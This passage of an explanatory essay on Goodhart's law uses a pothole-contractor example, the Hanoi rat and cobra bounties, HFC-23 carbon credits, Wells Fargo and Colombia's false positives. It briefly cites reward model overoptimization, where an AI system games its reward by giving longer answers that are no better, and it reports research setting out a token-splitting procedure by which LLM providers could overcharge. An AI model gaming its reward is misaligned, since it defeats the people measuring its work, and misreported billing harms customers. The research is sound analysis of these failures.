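where r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the noise in the measure and |g| is the length of g. The cosine appears squared because a distorted measure leads to a lower piece rate and also makes each unit of effort less useful. In the opposed case, cos²θ is about 0.05, which is where the 5% in the table comes from.

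A count can be precise and still badly distorted. If the city counts every hole without error, σ² is zero and the last factor is 1, but the surplus is only 5% of the best possible. A survey of drivers might respond to the contractor's work exactly as the value does, but be so noisy that rσ² equals |g|². Its cosine would be 1 and its last factor ½, so the surplus would be 50% of the best possible, about ten times what the exact count yields. The city could also improve the survey by asking more drivers, whereas recounting the holes would gain nothing. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, note that a principal may find it worthwhile to pay for a new measure with a smaller angle.

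Gibbons concludes that "alignment is more important than noise", but his version of the model assumes an agent who doesn't mind risk, so noise does no harm. Budde's formula multiplies the two factors, so either can ruin a measure. Some evidence suggests that firms consider both. In *Performance Measure Properties*, Van der Stede, Vargus and colleagues (2006) examined incentives for managers at car dealerships and found that the dealerships put most weight on measures that did better on risk, distortion and manipulation. The dealerships also used rewards decided afterwards, such as promotions, to deter manipulation. The study doesn't establish how much they gained by choosing measures this way.

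The angle can also mislead when tasks affect each other. In Budde's example, the principal values only one task, but the measure gives equal credit for a second. For instance, a city might care only about filling holes but pay equally for filling them and for sweeping out grit. By the simple formula, this measure scores ½. But if sweeping makes filling easier, the contractor ought to do some sweeping anyway, and with Budde's numbers the correct score is ¾. If the agent dislikes risk strongly enough, the principal does better with this measure than with an undistorted one that has the same signal-to-noise ratio. Budde concludes that a principal should compare the efforts a measure produces with the efforts it wants, since a measure that looks distorted by the formula may lead to nearly the right work.

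### Four ways for a measure to fail

Baker's analysis applies only when the agent responds to pay. Goodhart's law is broader, as the wedding-ring example showed, and people use the name for several failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four of them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Their terms "regulator", "goal" and "metric" correspond to the principal, the value and the measure here.

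| Variant | Why the measure fails | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors | Selection alone |
| Extremal | The old relationship doesn't hold at extreme scores | Selection alone |
| Causal | The principal's own intervention breaks the link | An intervention by the principal |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims acts on the measure | A second agent |

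Selection here means the principal picks from what already exists, such as the crews with the highest counts, without changing anything or offering a reward.

Regressional Goodhart arises if the city employs fifty crews on fixed wages and uses last month's counts to find the best one. The top crew is probably good, but it probably also had an easy month. If skill and luck vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a crew that filled 20 holes more than average is likely to be only about 10 holes better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, since selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which compares it to drafting basketball players on height alone, suggests that it is the easiest variant to overcome, because the principal can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores. The city can then better predict how the top crew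 will perform, but that crew is still the best choice unless the city knows that some counts are less reliable than others.

How much harm this does depends on how often very large errors occur. If errors follow a bell curve, a higher count is always some reason to expect a better crew. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this can stop being true when the gap between measure and goal has a long tail, meaning that huge discrepancies are not very rare. For example, a single burst water main that leaves hundreds of tiny holes on one crew's route could put that crew at the top of the list whatever its skill. The paper distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

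Extremal Goodhart is a failure of extrapolation. Suppose crews fill between zero and ten holes a year on most of the city's streets, and within this range the streets with more filled holes give a smoother ride. An official looking for the best-maintained street picks the one with the highest count, 90. That street's foundations have collapsed, and the patches no longer hold. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime. They also describe a milder form in which the relationship is the same everywhere but the principal's model of it is too simple. A curve can look like a straight line between zero and ten, and the error becomes large only further out. According to *Embedded Agency*, extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because they involve a sharp change in behaviour.

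In causal Goodhart, the principal acts on the system instead of choosing among existing cases. The city that doubled its asphalt order without hiring more crews made this mistake. A principal can also interfere with a step between the value and the measure. If a city judges its streets by the number of complaints and then cuts the hours of its complaints line, complaints will fall but the streets won't improve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from AI. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a system that learns to score well through length gives longer answers that are no better.

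Causal failures can happen even when the original model was correct. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that building many windmills in one area can change the wind enough to invalidate the model used to place them.

Adversarial Goodhart is the only variant that needs a strategic agent, and it need not involve pay. Suppose the city resurfaces the streets where the most holes have been filled, because it assumes they are in the worst condition. A developer who wants a new surface outside a block of flats could hire a crew to patch every hairline crack there. The city has offered the developer no reward for patches, but the developer knows how it chooses which streets to resurface. Manheim and Garrabrant link adversarial Goodhart to Campbell's law.

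They call it a "cobra effect" when the principal creates the problem by offering an incentive. In the usual form, the agent finds a cause of the measure that had been constant or unnoticed. Weather and traffic made all the potholes until the city began paying by the hole, which gave the contractor a reason to dig some. In another form, the agent changes none of the causes but pushes the measure so hard that regressional or extremal failures follow. The contractor on the two kinds of street seems to fit this second form, although "adversarial" is a harsh word for someone who does sound repairs and works hardest where the pay is best.

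Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between the goal and the measure. Baker's problem may hardly count as one by that definition. In the example with the two winters, the contractor makes no extra effort before the city introduces the piece rate, so value and count depend only on the weather and are perfectly correlated. At the full rate, the correlation falls only to 0.95, while the surplus from the contractor's extra effort falls from zero to −0.46. A city that waited for the correlation to break down before changing the contract could lose money for years.

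## Producing more of the thing that is counted

The contractor on the two kinds of street worked too hard in the wrong places, but the holes were already there. A contractor who digs a hole in order to fill it does something worse, because the city then pays for damage to its own streets. The same thing can happen whenever a principal pays agents for each harmful item they remove, because the agents benefit when there are more items.

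The count measures how many items the agent removes, while the principal cares about how many remain. Producing items in order to remove them is the usual form of the cobra effect, which is named after a probably untrue story about snakes in British India.

### When it pays to produce the item

Producing items for the bounty makes sense only if an item costs less to produce than the bounty pays and the buyer cannot tell a produced item from a found one.

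Buyers can sometimes tell, so the second condition is a matter of degree. Suppose the bounty is b, producing an item and handing it in costs c, and the buyer catches a produced item with probability p, refuses to pay for it and charges a fine of F. The agent's average profit per item is

(1 − p)b − pF − c

The pothole contractor makes $65 on each dug hole if nobody inspects. If the city catches a share p of the dug holes and each one caught brings a $200 fine on top of the lost $100 payment, the average profit per hole is 65 − 300p, which falls to zero when p is about 22%. With animals, p can be close to zero because a farmed rat looks just like a sewer rat, and the cost of raising the animal is then the only limit on production.

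The agent will also compare the profit from breeding animals with the profit from hunting wild ones. Suppose a bounty is 10, breeding an animal costs 6, and finding a wild one costs 2 while they are common. Hunting earns 8 and breeding earns 4, so everyone hunts. After a successful season the remaining animals are harder to find, and if the cost of finding one rises to 8, hunting earns only 2 while breeding still earns 4. So a bounty can start by rewarding honest hunting and then attract breeders once hunting has made wild animals scarce. A principal who responds to a falling count by raising the bounty makes breeding even more profitable.

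When the payments stop, the breeders are left with worthless animals that need feeding, and it is often easiest to let them go. Whether this leaves the principal worse off than before the payments began depends on how many they release. If a city has 10,000 wild rats and hunters cut the number to 6,000, releasing 3,000 farmed rats brings it to 9,000, which is still an improvement, but releasing 5,000 brings it to 11,000. Even then the surplus may not last, because food and shelter limit how many rats a city can support. The same limit makes it hard to reduce the population for long by hunting.

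### The rats of Hanoi

In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi feared bubonic plague. Researchers had recently linked the disease to rats and their fleas, and ships and trains were bringing rats from China. The city's new sewers suited the rats well, and some climbed the pipes and came out of the toilets in French homes.

The American historian Michael Vann came across the campaign against Hanoi's rats in 1995, when he requested a file in a French archive called "Destruction of Animals in the City". Vann told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that the file contained about a hundred forms listing the rats killed each day in two districts between April and July 1902. The daily totals began at a few hundred, were often between 7,000 and 14,000, and peaked at more than 20,000. Later they fell to a few dozen, and the last page reported none. The file didn't explain the figures,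 so Vann pieced the story together over many years from other archives, memoirs and medical records.

In Vann's account, the Vietnamese workers whom the city sent into the sewers went on strike. The city also offered a small bounty to anyone who killed a rat. According to *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), officials didn't want thousands of dead rats at city hall, so they asked for only the tails. This meant that a person could collect the bounty without killing a rat.

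After about three months, officials learned that rats without tails were running around just outside the city. People had been cutting off the tails and letting the rats go so they would breed. Investigators then found rat farms in suburban villages and a black market that brought in rats from all over Tonkin, in northern Vietnam.

According to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, the bounty was one cent per tail, and a pair of rats can have 35 to 70 offspring a year. A hunter who cut off the pair's tails got two cents whether the rats were killed or released, but only living rats could produce more tails. Farming took more work and gave the farmer control over the supply. The smugglers didn't need to breed rats, since the city could not tell where a tail had come from.

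The forms show that officials recorded very large numbers of dead rats, but it is less clear that the farms had anything to do with those numbers. In the interview with Franceschini, Vann places the hundreds of thousands of kills after the announcement of the bounty. But in the account on the radio programme Freakonomics, exterminators hired by the city killed the peak of 20,114 rats on 12 June, and the city turned to the public only because the exterminators were having no noticeable effect. Saigoneer gives the same order of events. If that order is right, the 20,114 figure, the most famous in the story, dates from before the tail bounty and can't be evidence of its effects.

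The explanation for the fall to zero in July also depends on what the forms count. If they count tails, the city might have discovered the farms and stopped paying. If they count kills by hired crews, a strike could explain the fall, and some accounts put the strike in July.

Other details vary between tellings, including those that come from Vann. The reward is a penny in one interview and a few cents in another, and in one later account it rises to four cents by 1904. People take the tails to the police station in some versions and to city hall in others. In some versions the peak is 20,112 rats on 21 June, but Vann told Franceschini that the daily count was "really a best guess". These differences don't matter much for the theory, but they are a reason not to base a precise argument on any one figure.

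The claim that the bounty left Hanoi with more rats is also less well supported than the claim that people farmed them. Vann told Saigoneer that the French were furious because their spending was increasing the number of rats, but none of these accounts includes a count of living rats before and after the bounty. The Hanoi case is good evidence that people will produce what a government pays them to destroy, but it gives little indication of how much this affected the city.

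### The cobra story

The better-known story is similar. On Freakonomics, the finance professor Vikas Mehrotra says that a British official in Delhi put a bounty on cobras, and people began to farm them. When the administration noticed and cancelled the bounty, the farmers released their snakes, leaving Delhi with many more cobras than before. Mehrotra gives no date and identifies the official only as "the British governor, or whoever". The German economist Horst Siebert named the effect after this story in his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*.

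The most detailed investigation is Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*. The society rescues snakes in India and wants people to stop using the term "cobra effect", so it is not neutral. However, it quotes newspapers and government files by date and reference number, so others can check its work.

Its best figures come from the Madras Presidency, a large province in southern India, which began paying two annas (threepence) for each venomous snake in 1872.

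| Period | Snakes killed | Rewards paid |
|---|---|---|
| March 1872 | 74 | 18 shillings and sixpence |
| March 1873 | 425,057 | £5,313 |
| The full year | More than 1.25 million | £15,728 |

The payments are consistent with the counts at threepence a snake. The increase isn't seasonal, because both monthly figures are for March. It could come from breeding or false claims, but it could equally come from news of the reward spreading across a province with many snakes, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

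In May 1873 the Madras government halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. That September a newspaper reported an allegation that some people had bred cobras for the money, but doubted it because there was so much wild land that the supply of snakes to catch seemed unlimited. The newspaper said the government seemed to have found snake-killing too expensive. Friends of Snakes Society concludes that the motive was financial and had nothing to do with fraud. That is a reasonable reading, although the government may have been worried about fraud as well.

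The rumour that people were breeding cobras for the reward still grew, and in 1876 an English local paper repeated the insinuation that nine-tenths of the cobras killed in Bengal had come from back yards. Bengal had reported 82,391 dead cobras for 1875, so the claim implied more than 74,000 home-bred snakes. A trial in Bengal in 1874 had collected only a handful, but it ran for six months from November, outside the snake season, and paid about a day's wage for dangerous work.

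By 1877 the idea was influencing official policy. The government of Bombay decided against paying more for dead snakes because a higher reward would be "simply to put a premium on breeding them". This clearly described the cobra effect more than a century before it had a name. But the government was predicting what people would do, and its resolution cited no case of anyone doing it.

Ten years later the same government asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether people were breeding snakes for the reward. Its secretary, H. M. Phipson, replied that this was "highly improbable" and that, as far as he knew, cobras had never bred in captivity. He thought the rumour probably came from people who picked up snake eggs in the jungle and kept them until they hatched, so they could claim the reward if the snakes were venomous. He saw no fraud in this and wanted the government to encourage it.

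Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser to the British government and a keen supporter of bounties, added an economic argument in 1891. He wrote that breeding venomous snakes would never pay because they take so long to grow. This correctly applies the first condition for producing the counted item, but it seems to assume that breeders would have to wait until the snakes were fully grown. Phipson's letter suggests that people could claim for newly hatched ones, which would make breeding much cheaper. His doubts about whether cobras would breed in a cage are therefore the stronger objection.

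Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation and no prosecution. None of the documents it quotes describes a mass release, and most concern Madras, Bombay and Bengal rather than Delhi. Vann, an academic historian, also thinks nobody can prove the cobra story, and told Freakonomics he would prefer the name "rat effect". Independent archival work would still be useful. The missing records can't rule out that a few people kept snakes in jars, but farms large enough to raise the number of cobras in a city would probably have left some trace.

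The story circulated long before Siebert. Mark Twain joked in his autobiography that the best way to increase the number of snakes in India was to pay a bounty on their scalps. The story is easy to believe because its logic is sound, which may be why so few people checked it.

### More pigs after a bounty

When a pest population grows after a bounty begins, the increase may have another cause. In 2007 the US Army post at Fort Benning, Georgia, began paying hunters $40 for the tail of each wild pig. Rob Holtfreter, an Auburn University researcher who was already studying the pigs, estimated that there were about 1,000 at the start. A year and a half later, hunters had turned in more than 1,000 tails, and he found that the population had grown.

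Hunters had opportunities to cheat. A local taxidermist told Freakonomics that a baby pig from a farm cost $5 or $10, and a meat processor recalled calls from people who wanted tails. Holtfreter noticed hunters reporting 30 kills in places where he thought nobody could have killed that many. But the post's wildlife staff had no record of bought tails, and most of the people interviewed doubted that cheating was widespread.

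Buying tails from a farm doesn't increase the number of pigs in the woods. The pigs there had more to eat because a drought had recently ended and the post gave hunters free cafeteria leftovers, including steaks and dinner rolls, to use as bait. Hunters would shoot three or four pigs from a group of 15 or 20, and the rest ate well and had more young. The programme did help to produce more pigs, but mainly by feeding them, so the increase didn't depend on anyone breeding pigs for the money.

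### Carbon credits for destroying a waste gas

The best measured case involves HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas. Factories create it as a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant, and for a long time many of them released it into the air. Under the rules of the time, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, created a scheme called the Clean Development Mechanism, which gave factories in developing countries one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, that they kept out of the air. They could sell the credits to governments and companies in rich countries, which used them to meet their own limits. A refrigerant factory could earn credits by installing an incinerator and burning its HFC-23. Leaving aside the incinerator's own emissions, the calculation was

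credits = tonnes of HFC-23 destroyed × 11,700

Michael Wara (2007), in *Is the global carbon market working?*, calculated that factories could earn almost twice as much from these credits as from selling the refrigerant. He estimated that the credits would cost their buyers about €4.7 billion, while paying the factories to capture and destroy the gas would cost about €100 million. At €10 per credit, that works out to about 20 cents to destroy enough gas to earn one credit.

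HFC-23 credits sold for far more than they cost to produce because the market set one price for all credits. They earned as much as credits from projects such as cutting carbon dioxide from power stations, where each tonne is expensive to cut.

The table shows what a factory could earn, at those prices, on each tonne of refrigerant it made. The share of waste gas varies between factories, and operators can change it by adjusting the process.

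| HFC-23 per tonne of refrigerant | Credits | Income at €10 a credit | Cost of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (1%) | 117 | €1,170 | about €23 |
| 20 kg (2%) | 234 | €2,340 | about €47 |
| 30 kg (3%) | 351 | €3,510 | about €70 |

A factory therefore had two ways to produce more of the waste it was paid to destroy. It could make more refrigerant, even at a loss, or it could run its process so that each ton of refrigerant came with more waste. A manufacturer would ordinarily want to reduce this waste, because it uses up raw materials that could have become refrigerant, but the credits made the waste worth more than the refrigerant.

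Inspection could not solve this, because a factory that produced extra HFC-23 and burned it had not lied, and an inspector with an accurate meter would confirm its count. No test of the gas could show whether the factory would have produced it without the payment, which is what the buyer needed to know.

Each credit allowed its buyer to emit another tonne of carbon dioxide. If the factory had created and burned the gas only to earn the credit, there was no real reduction to offset that tonne, and total emissions went up. HCFC-22 also damages the ozone layer, and extra production made it cheaper, which gave its users less reason to switch to something else.

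The scheme's designers anticipated part of the problem. They limited credits to factories that were already operating, capped the amount of refrigerant that could earn credits at past production levels, and capped the share of waste gas at 3%. These limits stopped factories from expanding endlessly to earn credits. But a factory below its caps still had a reason to move up to them, and the limits gave no factory a reason to become cleaner.

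Without such limits, waste gas production rose in Russia, where factories earned credits under Joint Implementation, a separate Kyoto scheme for industrialised countries. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, examined data from all the Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, another powerful greenhouse gas. They found that every project generated waste gas at unprecedented levels once it could earn credits by producing more.

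There were only a few such projects, and the study could not randomly assign credits to factories. But it compared each plant with its own past, and the increases came when the incentive did. It is unlikely that every plant became less efficient for technical reasons just as inefficiency became profitable. The evidence is much better than any from Hanoi or Madras, because the factories had to measure the gas to get paid and those records survived.

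In 2011 the board of the Clean Development Mechanism cut the share of waste gas that could earn credits to 1%. This reduced the reward for dirty production, but destroying each tonne was still profitable. The European Union, the largest buyer, stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market from May 2013.

That left factories with working incinerators but little financial reason to run them, and they could go back to venting the gas. In 2016 countries agreed to the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The amendment requires countries that ratify it to destroy HFC-23 from refrigerant production as far as practicable. Under that rule, a factory that makes more of the gas has more to destroy and earns no credits for doing it.

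## Splitting and fabricating items

A contractor paid per pothole filled can bill one hole as two, or bill for a hole that never existed. Billing one hole as two is an example of splitting, which turns one valuable item into several less valuable ones. It works whenever the contract is vague about what counts as one item. Billing for a nonexistent hole is fabrication, which creates items that only look real. It works when checks are rare, or when the checker also gains from a higher count.

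Splitting may cost the principal only the extra payment, but it does more harm when the agent has to break something to split it.

### Fossils and nails

In the 1930s, the palaeontologist Ralph von Koenigswald searched Java for early human remains. In the usual telling, he offered local people ten cents for each piece of early human bone, and found out too late that they were smashing large pieces into small ones to earn more.

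Breaking a fossil destroys information about its size and shape that scientists may need to classify it. *Von Koenigswald, Gustav Heinrich Ralph*, a biographical entry on Encyclopedia.com, describes how a printing error added one centimetre to the published length of a jaw from Java. Eugène Dubois, who had discovered Java Man, enlarged the pictures to match the printed figure. He then concluded that von Koenigswald had assigned the jaw to the wrong kind of human.

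Time magazine reported that von Koenigswald organised local people to pick up bones after every rain and eventually got "a hatful of humanlike fragments". This matches the setting of the story, but it isn't evidence that anybody smashed the bones for money, because erosion also breaks fossils. The story is more useful as an illustration of splitting than as proof of it.

The evidence for the Soviet nail factory story is weaker. In the story, planners set a target for the number of nails and the factory makes tiny ones, so they switch to a target for weight and it makes a few huge ones. The evidence for the huge nails is a cartoon from around 1960 in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. It shows a proud factory manager with his record output, a single gigantic nail hanging from a crane. The evidence for the tiny nails is anecdotal.

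Soviet planners usually set production targets in roubles at fixed prices, which is another reason not to take the story literally. But the joke exaggerated a real complaint. The economist Alec Nove wrote in 1977 that Soviet sheet steel was notoriously heavy and thick for this sort of reason. Another account describes a shoe factory that made 100,000 pairs for young boys, rather than men's shoes in a range of sizes, because it could make more pairs of small shoes from its allotment of leather.

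### Billing for AI by the token

Companies that sell access to large language models usually charge by the token, a fragment of text such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. The model produces its answer one token at a time. The customer sees the finished text, but only the provider sees which tokens the model produced.

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, analyse this as a principal-agent problem, with the customer as principal and the provider as agent. Unusually, the agent sets the terms of pay. In their example, a customer asks for the oldest city in the world and the model produces "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" instead, and charge for four. The provider's profit on an answer is

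price per token × tokens reported − cost of generating the answer − cost of choosing what to report

The cost of generating an answer depends on how many tokens the model produced, not how many the provider reports. If the provider splits tokens at random, the customer receives the same text, and choosing what to report costs almost nothing, so nearly all the extra revenue is profit.

Competition can make this worse. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens, and a rival offers the same model for $8 but reports 1.25 million tokens for every million it generates. Both earn $10 for the same text, but the dishonest provider looks cheaper.

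One possible defence is to make providers publish the probability the model gave each token. Providers commonly use top-p sampling, which lets the model choose only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, for example 0.95. A customer who found a reported token outside that set would have good grounds to dispute the bill. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest false split that passes this test is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

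A dishonest provider doesn't need the longest one, though. The researchers wrote a simple procedure for finding a split that is merely longer than the truth:

1. Start with the tokens the model really produced.
2. Take the token with the highest number in the model's vocabulary, which is usually a long one, and split it in two.
3. Repeat this a set number of times.
4. Check whether the model could have produced the resulting list. If so, report it. Otherwise, report the truth.

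One experiment tested this kind of splitting on answers to 600 prompts from a public chatbot site. With the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the provider could overcharge by up to 11.2% when p was 0.99, 1.8% at 0.95, and 0.28% at 0.90. More splits bring in more money if the list passes the check but make it less likely to pass, so the provider does best with a moderate number. Running the model again for the check cost much less than the overcharging brought in.

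These figures come from a setting, common in creative writing, that makes the model's word choices unusually random. The procedure worked only at such settings. The study shows that a provider could cheat this way but doesn't accuse any company of doing so. Its tests used models that anyone can download. A provider with a secret model could also misreport the probabilities, leaving the customer with nothing to check the bill against.

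### Charging by the character

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging for each character instead. Their argument assumes that the price of an answer is the sum of the prices of its tokens:

1. If two ways of splitting the same text had different prices, the provider would gain by reporting the more expensive one. To remove that temptation, every split of a text must cost the same.
2. Each single character is also a token in the model's vocabulary, so one way to split any text is into single characters.
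3. The price of any text must therefore equal the sum of the prices of its characters.

If every character has the same price, the only rule left is to charge that price times the number of characters. "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider splits it, and the customer can count them.

A provider sets the new price by multiplying its price per token by the average number of tokens per character. If that average is 0.25, a price of $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters. The average profit margin stays the same, but some answers now earn more than others. In tests with the small Llama model, a provider with a 20% margin under the old system would still have made a profit on 92.4% of answers. The losses came from answers with few characters per token, including many that were not in English. A provider might give worse service to customers who receive such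 answers, though it would also have a reason to design tokens that contain more characters.

The researchers acknowledge that charging by the character removes the reward for splitting but not for padding. A provider can still train its model to give longer answers. They also cite work on providers that could add tokens to the hidden reasoning some models do before they answer. Counting characters offers little protection there, because customers can't count the characters in text they never see.

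### When the checker gains from the count

People who bred rats to collect the bounty on their tails had to feed them first, but claiming payment for a pothole that doesn't exist costs almost nothing. The profit from inventing items therefore depends mainly on the chance of getting caught, which depends on what the checker stands to gain.

Suppose the supervisor who approves the contractor's bill suspects that one entry is false. Confirming this would take $5 worth of the supervisor's time. The city also pays the supervisor a $10 bonus for every filled hole in the district, so rejecting the entry would cost the supervisor $15. Approving it carries a 2% chance of a $500 fine from an auditor, an average cost of $10, so a supervisor who cares only about money approves it.

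Without the bonus, rejecting the entry would cost only $5, and the same supervisor would reject it. In general, the supervisor rejects a false entry when

s × L > g + k

where s is the chance that somebody else discovers it, L is the penalty for having approved it, g is the supervisor's gain from the higher count and k is the cost of checking. With the bonus, the city would need to raise the chance of discovery above 3% or the fine above $750. The contractor's own penalty doesn't appear in the formula, so a harsher punishment for the contractor does nothing to make the supervisor more careful.

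### Wells Fargo's unauthorised accounts

The American bank Wells Fargo told investors that its main strategy was cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. From at least 2000 until 2016, it published the number of accounts and products per household as proof that the strategy was working.

In the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, the bank admitted how it had produced that number. Its branch division raised its sales plans nearly every year until 2013. By about 2010, many people in the division thought the plans were far too high to meet by selling products that customers wanted. The pressure to meet them came from more than bonuses. Managers judged everyone from tellers to regional executives partly on the number of products sold, and many employees believed they could lose their jobs for missing a target.

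Thousands of employees responded with what people at the bank called "gaming". They forged signatures to open accounts and created PINs for debit cards that nobody had requested. Some replaced customers' phone numbers and email addresses so that the customers wouldn't hear about the new accounts or receive satisfaction surveys.

Some products earned credit only if the customer appeared to use them, but employees also got around this. When a new account needed a minimum deposit, they moved money into it from the customer's other accounts without permission. A bill-payment service counted only after the customer made a payment, so employees encouraged customers to make a token one.

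Employees also did a good deal of splitting, talking customers into second checking or savings accounts they didn't need. In 2012 a senior employee suggested ending incentive payments for more than one checking-type account per customer per day, which suggests that branches were opening several for the same customer in one day.

From 2002 to 2016, Wells Fargo opened millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and products. Between 2011 and 2016, it referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300. Almost all who were dismissed or resigned worked in the branches.

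The fake accounts also made later targets harder to reach. Managers set each year's goals above the previous year's sales and rarely adjusted for fake sales, so an honest employee could face a target inflated by other employees' fake accounts.

The bank's investigators had warned the division's leaders for years. One wrote in 2004 that he wanted the executive who later became head of the division to be "constantly aware of this growing plague". But her pay depended partly on growth in products per household. In 2012 the manager of deposit products wrote that she was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric". The division's head and other leaders led the board to believe that individual employees were to blame, and in 2015 the division gave a federal regulator information that played down the problem.

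By 2013 the published number of products per household was a poor guide to the bank's success. It rose by 0.11 that year. Of this, 0.04 came from adding a new type of product to the calculation, and the rest from products that customers had not used for at least a year. The division later developed a count of only active products but decided not to publish it, partly because its leaders feared that investors would ask about past sales.

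Settlements with two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles made the scale of the misconduct public in September 2016. The bank dropped its sales goals that year. Three sharp falls in its share price removed about $7.8 billion from its market value. According to Business Insurance's *Wells Fargo to pay $3B to US authorities to resolve account probe*, the bank had paid more than $4 billion in fines and penalties by early 2020. In February 2020 it agreed to pay another $3 billion. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that this included $500 million for investors, and that the bank admitted to creating false records and identity theft. In return, prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution for three years. The Federal Reserve limited the bank's size from 2018 until June 2025.

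### Colombia's false positives

Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in 2002 and expanded the army's war against left-wing guerrillas. Over the next six years, soldiers across the country lured or abducted civilians, killed them, placed weapons on their bodies and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these murders "false positives".

*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) describes a secret directive of November 2005 that offered payments for killing or capturing members of illegal armed groups. In principle the money was for civilian informants, but the directive didn't exclude soldiers, and some received it. The directive limited the number of rewards for guerrilla leaders but not for ordinary fighters. A unit didn't need a superior's approval before an operation, and could use intelligence gathered afterwards to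 justify a killing.

Many rewards were informal, and included medals, promotions and time off. One soldier told a United Nations investigator that a killing earned his unit 15 days off, and that soldiers tried to "earn" vacation time before important holidays.

Some of the fabrication was careless. Investigators found victims with their boots on the wrong feet, or with a finger on the trigger of a gun that nobody had fired. Soldiers had little reason to be careful because they were unlikely to be punished. The United Nations investigator cited estimates that up to 98.5% of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished. The government's totals were also implausible. For 2002 to 2007, they implied that more than 50,000 guerrillas had been killed, captured or demobilised, although estimates put the guerrillas' strength at about 15,000.

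Acemoglu and colleagues adapted Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model to this setting. In simplified form, the army's measure of a unit's success is

real guerrillas killed + α × civilians killed and misreported

where α runs from 0 to 1 and is higher where the courts are worse at exposing false reports. Stronger rewards should increase both kinds of killing. If the civilian deaths were accidents of a more aggressive campaign, they should rise together with the deaths of real guerrillas. If soldiers murdered civilians for the rewards, the civilian deaths should rise most where courts are weak, without a matching rise in real guerrilla deaths.

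The researchers tested this on 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010, using records a Jesuit research centre had compiled from press reports, clergy and local organisations. To measure how weak local courts were before the rewards began, they used the share of complaints about public officials that concerned the judiciary. They also recorded how many of the army brigades in each municipality had a colonel in command. The army had grown so fast that it had to give colonels jobs previously reserved for generals. Promotion to general is the hardest step in an officer's career, so a colonel had more to gain from a high count than a general did.

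The average number of false-positive incidents per municipality rose from 0.010 a year before 2003 to 0.132 in the years of strong rewards, then fell to 0.007. Incidents in which the army killed real guerrillas rose only slightly at first, from 0.41 to 0.44. The study then compared municipalities to estimate how many incidents there would have been under different conditions.

| If the rewards had stayed but... | False-positive incidents | Incidents with real guerrillas killed |
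|---|---|---|
| every municipality had the lowest level of complaints about its courts | about 10% fewer | about 1% more |
| generals had commanded every brigade | about 7% fewer | about 2% fewer |

The 1% increase is too small to distinguish from no effect. Weak courts were associated with more false positives but not with more real guerrilla deaths, which supports the explanation that soldiers murdered civilians for rewards.

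The estimates are small compared with a thirteenfold rise, but the method can't detect an increase that happened everywhere at once. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that ending the rewards may have mattered much more than either change in the table. They also say their estimates aren't strictly causal. The result for courts is more robust than the result for colonels. When they allowed each municipality its own long-term trend, the estimate for colonels shrank by 30% to 50%, and in some versions it was no longer statistically significant.

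The army ended the rewards after the press reported the murder of 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá, in 2008. The difference between brigades led by colonels and those led by generals then disappeared, even though colonels were commanding more brigades than ever. This suggests that the colonels' earlier results were not due to their having less experience or being worse at discipline.

### The court's count of victims

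The Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a transitional court, is still establishing how many people died. El País' *JEP advierte que habría 21.000 casos adicionales de falsos positivos* (2026) reports that the court raised its count from 6,402 victims in 2021 to 7,837 in April 2026, and warned of about 21,000 further possible cases. By November the count had reached 7,961 victims between 1990 and 2016, according to El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026).

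That total comes from the court's investigative register. In June, El País' *De 2.374 falsos positivos determinados por la JEP* (2026) reported that the court had established a smaller number in detail, 2,374 killings, with 1,956 victims fully identified. The Jesuit centre's records contained only 1,513 victims for 1988 to 2011, so the economists' data probably missed most of the killings. If fewer reports came from places with weak courts, the study may have underestimated how much the courts mattered.

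The court's penalties depend partly on whether the accused admit what they did. In July 2026 it upheld restorative sanctions for 12 former members of the La Popa battalion. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP confirma sanciones propias impuestas a 12 exintegrantes del Batallón ‘La Popa’* (2026) reports that their crimes had 135 victims and that all 12 accepted responsibility. In October the court sentenced a former commander of the battalion, the retired colonel Juan Carlos Figueroa, to six years and three months in detention. According to Radio Santa Fe's *JEP dicta sentencia contra excomandante del Batallón La Popa de Valledupar* (2026), the court held him responsible as the soldiers' superior.

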